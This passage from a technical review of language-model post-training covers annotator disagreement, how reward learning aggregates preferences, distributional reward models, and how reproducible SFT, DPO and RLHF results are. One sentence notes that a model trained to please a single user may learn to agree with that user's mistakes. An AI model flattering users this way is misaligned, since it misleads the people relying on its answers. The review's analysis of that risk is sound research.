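A label may also reflect no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes labels that reflect a stable preference, labels that reflect a weak preference partly formed by the task, and labels that reflect no preference. Researchers can't yet tell which kind a given label is.

People may also find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice hides. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For each of 107 prompts, they asked three of 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two people.

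That figure is weaker evidence of shared but plural views than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Participants' written reasons, some of which appealed to local custom or history, are better evidence.

### Groups and countries

Most preference datasets can't show how people's judgments of a prompt differ, because only one person judged each prompt. Examples include Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, roughly 80% of which came from about 20 crowdworkers at one stage, and PRISM, a 2024 dataset of judgments by 1,500 people from 75 countries. PRISM's participants were less varied than the number of countries suggests, since over 65% were white and over 40% came from the United States or Britain (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, *PLURAL*,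 2026).

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people chosen to represent the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose among four responses, three of which differed in the values they expressed. For someone struggling with a loss, for instance, one response might appeal to faith and another to the passage of time. In every country, people's choices clustered around the balanced responses but spread widely in all directions. The researchers had picked responses to bring out such differences, so ordinary pairs of responses would probably divide people less.

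When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. By the researchers' measure, this matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The researchers also sampled four answers at a time from a single model, and in 60% to 80% of cases none of the four expressed traditional values or put security first. An annotator who wants such an answer can't choose it, so the resulting data would understate disagreement.

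Values differ between countries on average. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier on answers to an international survey of values, and it identified which of five countries a person came from 89.4% of the time. But a classifier can combine small differences on many questions, so people within each country may still vary widely in their answers.

### What training does with a 60/40 split

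Suppose 60% of people prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the gap between their rewards is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the RLHF optimum has odds of

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = e^{\ln(1.5)/\beta} = 1.5^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the policy gives A 60% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 weakens the penalty on drift, and the policy then gives A about 98% of the time. DPO has the same target policy. SFT on answers these people wrote would give A 60% of the time, if people write what they prefer.

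| Share who prefer A | RLHF or DPO, β = 1 | RLHF or DPO, β = 0.1 | SFT on people's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 51% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | Over 99.9% | 75% |

Developers often replace annotators' individual labels with a majority vote before training, which removes any record of how divided the annotators were. The reward model then learns only which response the majority preferred, and its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows.

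The labels don't show which of these results is best. If the 40% who chose B missed an error in it, the model should always give A. If they simply like B better, always giving A still gives 60% of users the answer they prefer, compared with $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ if the model reproduces the split, although reproducing it sounds fairer. Keeping both answers probable helps mainly when something in the conversation indicates which one the user wants, or when variety is valuable in itself.

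There is little evidence on how much real demonstrations vary between writers. Demonstrations have no simple equivalent of an agreement rate, because two good answers to the same prompt almost never match word for word. The Reddit summaries in Stiennon's project clearly varied in quality, but each post had only one summary, so the data can't separate the writer's effect from the post's.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

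With more than two responses, a reward model can rank one response above another that most people prefer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, often the annotator's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

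The reason lies in the loss. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$. Where the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest, the wins that the model predicts for each response equal the wins it had in the data:

$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side increases with $r(a)$, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all responses, and a reward model that can represent any set of scores.

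Suppose the example also has a response C, and 60% of people rank the three responses A, B, C from best to worst, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the other responses with 60% of the vote, but B has the highest average vote share and so gets the highest reward, 0.31 above A's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the optimal RLHF policy produces B about 95% of the time. If C were left out of the comparisons, the optimal policy would produce A 98% of the time. Which response wins can therefore depend on which others developers include.

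The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. Suppose including this information lowers the benefit to 80% of users by one unit each and raises it for the other 20% by ten units each. Average benefit rises by 1.2 units, but the chatbot learns to leave the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Reward learning does rank responses by average benefit when people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response,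 as simple random error would. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage, since it limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands.

### Modelling the spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested this on Anthropic's data, in which the hidden context was whether crowdworkers had been instructed to judge helpfulness or harm. They counted how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The cautious versions of the reward model scored each response near the bottom of its range.

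| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for a set of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probabilities for a set of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the modelled spread cautiously, which lowered accuracy by about two points. Modelling the spread did not help by itself. Caution suits this case because a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one. Where people differ only in taste, the same rule would favour answers that nobody dislikes much. The researchers did not train a policy with these reward models.

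Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the idea on disagreement between people, measuring how well reward models could identify the pairs on which annotators diverged. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored below 0.5, even when trained on every annotator's label. A mean-and-variance model scored 0.615 and predicted individual preferences as accurately as the ordinary models, at about 66%. It used each annotator's strength of preference, so it needed several detailed labels for every training pair. The original method of Siththaranjan and colleagues did worse on the same data, scoring 0.549 with 53.3% accuracy. Modelling the spread can therefore identify some contested pairs, but not reliably.

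### Separate models and protection for minorities

A developer who knows which group a user belongs to can train a model for that group. Agarwal and colleagues did this for five countries. They used language models to turn answers from the survey of values into about 500,000 comparisons, then trained a model on each country's share with DPO. On a separate measure of national culture, the error was up to 27.7% lower than with the alternatives they tried. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the results more typical of their countries' values, but the prompts were chosen because the two models' scores differed most on them. Language models made the comparisons, so the experiment shows that DPO can teach a model a country's average values, but not that people would prefer the resulting assistant. The method also does little for people whose values differ from their country's average.

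Training a model towards particular values works only if the responses being compared differ in how they reflect those values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried this with SFT, DPO and GRPO, using GPT-4o to choose the preferred responses. When the candidates were sampled independently from language models, win rates over the original model stayed close to chance. They rose to between about 70% and 90% when one model wrote four candidates together under an instruction to represent diverse values. GPT-4o also scored the results, but it did so in both conditions.

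Training a separate reward model for each person would avoid averaging across people, but each person provides very little data. The median annotator made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues released. At about a third of a bit of information per label, 67 comparisons provide roughly 24 bits. That may be enough to match someone to one of a few known types, but not to learn their tastes from scratch. A model trained to please one user may also learn to agree with that user's mistakes.

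Another approach is to protect whichever group does worst. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, trains the policy to maximise the lowest expected reward among the groups:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

Suppose one group wants A, the other wants B, and each gains equally from its preferred answer. The policy that does best for the worse-off group then gives each answer half the time, so half of all users get what they want, whatever the sizes of the groups. Majority rule would satisfy 60% of users if the groups were 60% and 40%, and 95% if they were 95% and 5%. The loss compared with majority rule is therefore largest when the minority is small, unless its members have much more at stake. The method also needs to know or infer the groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work on methods of this kind, including MaxMin-RLHF, relied on simulated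 disagreement, with researchers deciding what people would disagree about and how often. The MaxMin-RLHF results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would handle real annotators.

### Written rules for annotators

Developers can also reduce disagreement before training by telling annotators what to prefer. The projects with detailed instructions had higher agreement than Bai's, though they also used different tasks and people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives more direct evidence. Reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text format. Data produced under clear annotation rules substantially improved the models' scores on every benchmark.

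Removing contested labels is less clearly useful. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering usually made their reward model less accurate. Labels that contractors gave with low confidence were still worth including, and leaving out the contractors who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. The HelpSteer3 models' success on benchmarks doesn't settle whether removing contested labels helps, because those benchmarks have set answers and so can't measure whether a model recognises that people disagree.

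Rules are most useful for reducing disagreement caused by mistakes and different readings of the task. On matters of taste or value, they replace the annotators' preferences with those of whoever wrote the rules, and higher agreement then shows only that annotators followed them. Using language models as annotators has a similar effect. In *TaP*, the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people.

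The usual automatic tests also make it hard to tell whether any of these remedies works. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge named a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed, about as often as in pairs where they agreed (73.1%). In WildBench, a benchmark that uses such a judge, they found six unclear prompts where one of the models asked what the user meant, and that reply lost in five of the six.

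## Whether the results can be reproduced

A team that repeats a post-training experiment can get a different result if its data, code, random seed or test differs from the original. The seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A difference in any of the four can change a score by more than many published gains.

### Different data and base models

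In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues trained 1,070 SFT models under controlled conditions to see which effects of the training data hold across base models. They used 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters from English, Chinese and Japanese projects. The ten training sets, all in English, covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. Most runs used 1,000 examples.

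In many models and tasks, gains were larger when the base model already predicted the training text well. This predicted gains better than topic similarity between the training set and the test, although ten training sets are few for such a correlation. Gains also correlated with the size of the weight changes about 60% of the way through the network, even though the largest changes were near the output. This agrees with Zhao's finding that the middle layers were the best to train. Scores on tests of similar skills, such as the two mathematics benchmarks, improved together across models.

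The effects of particular datasets varied more. Two datasets could complement each other in one model and conflict in another, and some models gained from almost every dataset while others barely improved. LIMA's 1,000 examples, which had done well with human judges, gave no substantial gains compared with Alpaca or UltraChat. A pattern that appears in ten base models is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run, but a difference between two models on one dataset could be partly noise.

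Harada and colleagues also found that training on 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 did not consistently improve accuracy, whereas Raghavendra's mathematics scores kept rising over a similar range. This may be because Raghavendra tested models on the task they were trained on, while Harada's 12 benchmarks were mostly unrelated to any one training set.

When language models label preference data, the choice of model can matter little. *Tulu 3* (2024) used five models to label responses to the same 10,000 prompts and ran DPO on each set of labels. The average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3.

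### Details of the program

Even SFT results can depend on details that a paper may not mention. Training programs often split a batch of examples into parts to save memory. If one part has 100 tokens and another has 900, averaging the loss within each part gives every token in the first part nine times the weight of a token in the second. The Tülu 3 team summed the losses instead, which weights all tokens equally, and generally got better results.

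RLHF has many more such details. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, using the posts and human comparisons that OpenAI had released. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and documented 25 details, including these:

- **Stopping.** Many programs use one token both to end a response and to fill unused space in a batch. Training ignores the filler, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens.
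- **Unfinished responses.** The reward model learns only from its output at the end token, so its score for a response without one is meaningless. The team gave such responses a fixed score of −1. They also shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which gives the −1 a stable meaning.
- **Dropout.** This common technique switches off random parts of a network during training. PPO compares the old and new probabilities of the same tokens, and dropout changes those probabilities even when the policy hasn't changed, so the team disabled it.
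- **Reward scaling.** Dividing rewards by their spread in each batch gave shorter summaries and lower win rates. Among summaries of equal length, it made little difference.

Huang and colleagues had to guess at details that OpenAI had not documented. OpenAI had trained on a million responses but had only 116,722 posts, so the team assumed that it had reused each post eight or nine times. OpenAI's paper and code differed on the reward model's initial weights, and the team followed the code.

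The reproduction matched the direction of OpenAI's scaling curves. Larger models wrote summaries closer to the human ones, and larger reward models predicted human choices more accurately, at 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% for the three sizes. Win rates after PPO also rose with size, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger models also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. Huang and colleagues describe the curves as similar but don't measure how far apart they are. An exact match was unlikely because Huang's team used different base models, had a model judge the summaries instead of contractors, and used one learning rate for every stage, while OpenAI tuned the rate for each stage separately.

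### Why RLHF has more ways to fail

SFT trains one model on fixed text, and the loss on held-out text shows how well the model fits it. RLHF with PPO trains a reward model, a policy and usually a value function, and errors in one affect the others. The policy also generates its own training data, so a small early difference between two runs changes the data each run later trains on.

The KL coefficient $\beta$ also makes results harder to reproduce, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. The optimal RLHF policy depends on the reward $r$ and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$. Huang's four 2.8-billion-parameter reward models, trained with different seeds, were almost equally accurate, but the spread of their scores varied by about 15%. With the same $\beta$, a wider spread has the same effect as a weaker KL penalty.

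Two of Huang's four PPO runs with the smallest models, at 1 billion parameters, drifted to KL divergences of around 50 and 85. These runs scored higher than the other two on the penalised reward, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One policy had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. A poor reward model may have contributed, since the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger sizes.

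The choice of prompts can also spoil a run. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, describes an RLHF stage on HelpSteer3 prompts in which the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. Its developers used prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data for the final model. They also lowered the scores of overlong responses, but only when the raw score was positive. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so this rule could penalise different responses under two reward models that agree on every comparison.

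### Changing only the seed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training sets and schedules. They then retrained one SFT configuration three times with different seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider range than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. In the run that scored 68.7, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so part of the drop was a formatting failure. The model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, which suggests that a behaviour can be stable across seeds even when accuracy varies.

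Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with SFT, DPO, RLVR and other methods on grade-school mathematics problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts, not from people. The table includes Li's results for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Measure | Runs | Standard deviation, points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Greek problems | 3 | 4.4 | Kirouane and Petrocheilos |
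| SFT | GSM8K | 3 | 0.59 | Li |
| DPO | GSM8K | 3 | 0.61 | Li |
| DPO, in a separate set of runs | GSM8K | 5 | 2.27 | Li |
| RLVR | GSM8K | 3 | 0.57 | Li |
| Reward model, 6.9 billion parameters | Agreement with human choices | 4 | 0.4 | Huang and colleagues |

Standard deviations from three to five runs are rough, as the two DPO rows show. For DPO at 3 billion parameters, Li had only two runs, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li gives the standard deviation as 2.01, but the formula used for the RLVR figure in the table would give 2.84.

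Li's first runs showed almost no variation between seeds because of a bug. The component that shuffled the data kept its default seed whatever seed Li chose, so supposedly separate runs were identical. Li fixed this and repeated the runs at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion, but the results at 7 billion still lack real variation between seeds. The five-seed DPO figure is also doubtful. It comes from a comparison of 20 DPO variants, 12 of which finished with exactly the same loss under every seed. Yet Li reports a spread in accuracy for all 20, which sampling can't explain because the test always took the model's most likely answer.

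Other measurements cover narrow tasks. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the largest standard deviation over five seeds on a set of older classification tests was 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2). No seed, including the popular choice of 42, was reliably better than the rest. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) measured political agreement over three seeds and found that DPO varied less than SFT on all three base models.

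Comparing two stages within the same seed can remove much of this noise. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains models to describe internal states in words. DPO raised their scores by 0.089 over SFT, and the gain had a standard deviation of only 0.010 across five seeds. The paper compares each DPO score with the SFT score from the same seed, so random variation carried over from SFT cancels out.

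Few measurements exist for PPO on human comparisons, and Huang's four seeds per model size are among the most informative. One reason there are so few is cost. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full RLHF run "prohibitively expensive" even as a way to test a reward model. They built cheaper tests to predict the outcome of a full run.

### What a single run can show

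If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Chance alone produces a difference larger than

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.8\,\sigma$$

about one time in 20. Lambert reports how much scores varied when the Olmo 3 team ran the same tests three times on each of 14 finished models. The table applies the formula to those figures and to the seed measurements above.

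| Source of noise | Standard deviation | Smallest difference two single runs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| Repeating IFEval | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| Repeating AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| Repeating GPQA, a set of hard science questions | 1.48 | 4.1 |
| Retraining with DPO, Li's lower figure | 0.61 | 1.7 |
| Retraining with DPO, Li's higher figure | 2.27 | 6.3 |
| Retraining with SFT in Greek | 4.4 | 12.2 |

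The Olmo 3 figures contain no training noise, so a comparison of two training methods on GPQA needs a gap of more than 4.1 points. A real difference of exactly the threshold size would still go undetected half the time. To detect a difference $\Delta$ nine times out of ten, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that each method needs

$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. For their own largest effect, 6.3 points, that means 11 runs of each method, and for a 3.2-point effect it means 40. They could afford neither.

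Choosing the best of several runs can also create a gap between methods. Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates on a new base model, then several seeds on the best settings. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 3.5 points using Li's higher standard deviation for DPO. Comparing that run with a single run of another method is misleading. Choosing the best run is still worthwhile for a developer, because a model from a lucky training run really is better, whereas a lucky test score disappears on a retest.

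### Human raters, model judges and length

Many studies collect too few comparisons to measure win rates precisely. With 300 comparisons, the number of test prompts in *LIMA*, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost 6 points either way. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons. Rater errors also make real differences look smaller. If one model's response is better on 60% of prompts and raters identify the better response 84% of the time, the measured win rate is only about 57%.

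A model judge is cheaper, so researchers can use more prompts, but this doesn't remove any bias in the judge. Lambert writes that RLHF has produced massive gains on automatic chat tests such as AlpacaEval without proportional gains on Arena, where users vote. He gives two examples from 2024. *Direct Nash Optimization* reported that a 7-billion-parameter model beat models such as GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, and *Self-Rewarding Language Models* reported scores for a 70-billion-parameter model that Lambert calls unrealistically strong. He says such models did not match, in real use, the much larger models they had reportedly beaten. Results also depend on the judge's version, so nobody can repeat a win rate exactly once the provider withdraws that version.

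AlpacaEval and WildBench now correct for length by estimating how much the judge's preference rises with length and removing that part from the score. Huang and colleagues used a simpler check, comparing SFT and PPO summaries whose lengths were similar relative to the human-written summary. PPO's summaries won more often at every length, so length alone doesn't explain its advantage in that experiment. Neither method shows whether a longer answer won because it was padded or because it was more complete. If it was more complete, the correction removes a real improvement. Lambert's example of a useful increase in length is Starling Beta, a model trained with PPO that gave longer answers and rose ten places in Arena.

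### Gains that shrank on retesting

Some of the least reliable claims are based on small mathematics tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics (mostly RLVR) or with SFT. They used the same software, hardware and number of repeats for each model. One of their tests, AIME 2024, has 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points, and changing the sampling temperature could change it by up to 15.

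Several comparisons started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. This model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. With that much variation, two models' scores must differ by about 13 points to show a real difference if each is tested once, or by about 4 points if each score is an average of ten runs. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further reinforcement learning, but their three models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% when retested. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same starting model, reached 37.0% and kept its lead on most of the other tests.

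RLVR did better when it started from base models. It raised the MATH500 score of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math from 51.7% to 73.5%, though Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 74.7%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning tends to overfit, because its gains shrink on the newer AIME 2025 problems. Their figures support this for only some models. LIMR, trained from a 7-billion-parameter base model, gained 10 points on the 2024 problems and lost about 1 on the 2025 ones, but DeepScaleR gained 8.3 points over its starting model on the 2024 problems and 8.0 on the 2025 ones. Their finding that SFT gives larger and more reliable gains should also be read with caution, because the SFT models learned from the reasoning of stronger models, and the weak results for reinforcement learning came mainly from models that had already been trained that way.

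They also looked for the loss of variety that others had reported after reasoning training, but found no consistent sign of it. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model fell from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten. This fits the earlier finding that a base model catches up given many attempts, but not the stronger claim that it usually overtakes the trained one. The lead of s1.1, an SFT model, grew from 5.7 points to 13.5.

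Poorly tuned baselines can also inflate gains. The Tülu 3 team compared DPO variants and got its best results from a version that divides each log-probability by the length of the response. By the team's account, the original DPO paper had already proposed this version, but nobody found settings that made it work well until SimPO's developers did in 2024. In the Tülu 3 tests, the tuned version did better than SimPO. This is one team's experience, but it shows how a new method can beat a baseline that only needed better settings.

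### Rankings that change with model size

Li's main finding is that the best method on small models can be the worst on larger ones. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems solved:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 |

Only adapters were trained in the 7-billion-parameter models, while all the weights were trained in the smaller ones. Li checked this difference at 3 billion parameters, where it hardly mattered. The scoring rule matters much more and accounts for most of SimPO's lead over SFT at 7 billion parameters. The test counted an answer only if it appeared in the required form. Under a looser rule, Li reports, SFT's score at that size rises by 3.9 points to about 80.3%, and SimPO's falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9%.

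The settings may also have hurt SimPO on the smaller models. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, multiplies the gap by $\beta$, and trains the model to make the result exceed a margin $\gamma$. Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, so the gap must reach 5, which makes tokens in the preferred response about 150 times as likely, on average, as those in the other response.

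Li also reports that no variant of DPO significantly beat the original, and concludes that the choice of loss function changes the score by about one point. The experiment wasn't sensitive enough to support that conclusion. With five runs per variant, a standard deviation of 2.27 and Li's strict significance threshold for 19 comparisons, a variant would need a true advantage of about 7.5 points to reach significance 80% of the time. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than the original. ORPO combines preference training with SFT, and its score of 53.9% is close to that of SFT alone.

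The loss of benchmark performance after RLHF also varies between projects. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports Anthropic's finding that RLHF, without any pretraining updates, lowered the scores of small models but raised those of its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. InstructGPT's scores fell on several benchmarks at 175 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the difference.

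Wang and colleagues cite Li's reversal as a reason not to trust the exact best setting from a small model, so their procedure carries over a range of good splits instead. They excluded budgets below 5,000 examples from their main analysis because scores at those budgets were noisy and sometimes fell as data increased.

### What other researchers can repeat

Leading commercial laboratories release too little information for anyone else to repeat their training. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, doesn't give the model's size, training data or training method. Outsiders can test the finished model, but they can't retrain it without one of the stages, so they can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF.

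Huang's reproduction was possible because OpenAI had published the data, code and a trained model from its earlier summarisation work. Huang and colleagues released the models and training logs for every seed, including the failed ones. Harada and colleagues published their fine-tuned models and benchmark results, and Hochlehnert's retests relied on models other teams had made public. Retesting such models takes little computing compared with retraining them.

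Most university groups lack the computing power to retrain a current open model, even when every file is available. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, Lambert reports that the team tried four learning rates for SFT, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 GPU hours. A later extension of the reinforcement learning stage ran on 224 GPUs for 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU hours. Developing a recipe can take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final runs, and the Tülu 3 team ran roughly a thousand or more experiments and evaluations before its final model.

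Open recipes also leave the human part of RLHF largely untested. Huang and colleagues reused the choices of OpenAI's contractors, the Tülu 3 team had GPT-4o judge responses, and the developers of Rufus-Air took their rewards from an existing public reward model. Other researchers can rerun this work without collecting new human judgements. Someone would have to pay for a second set of human comparisons and train on it to find out whether different annotators would have produced a different model.
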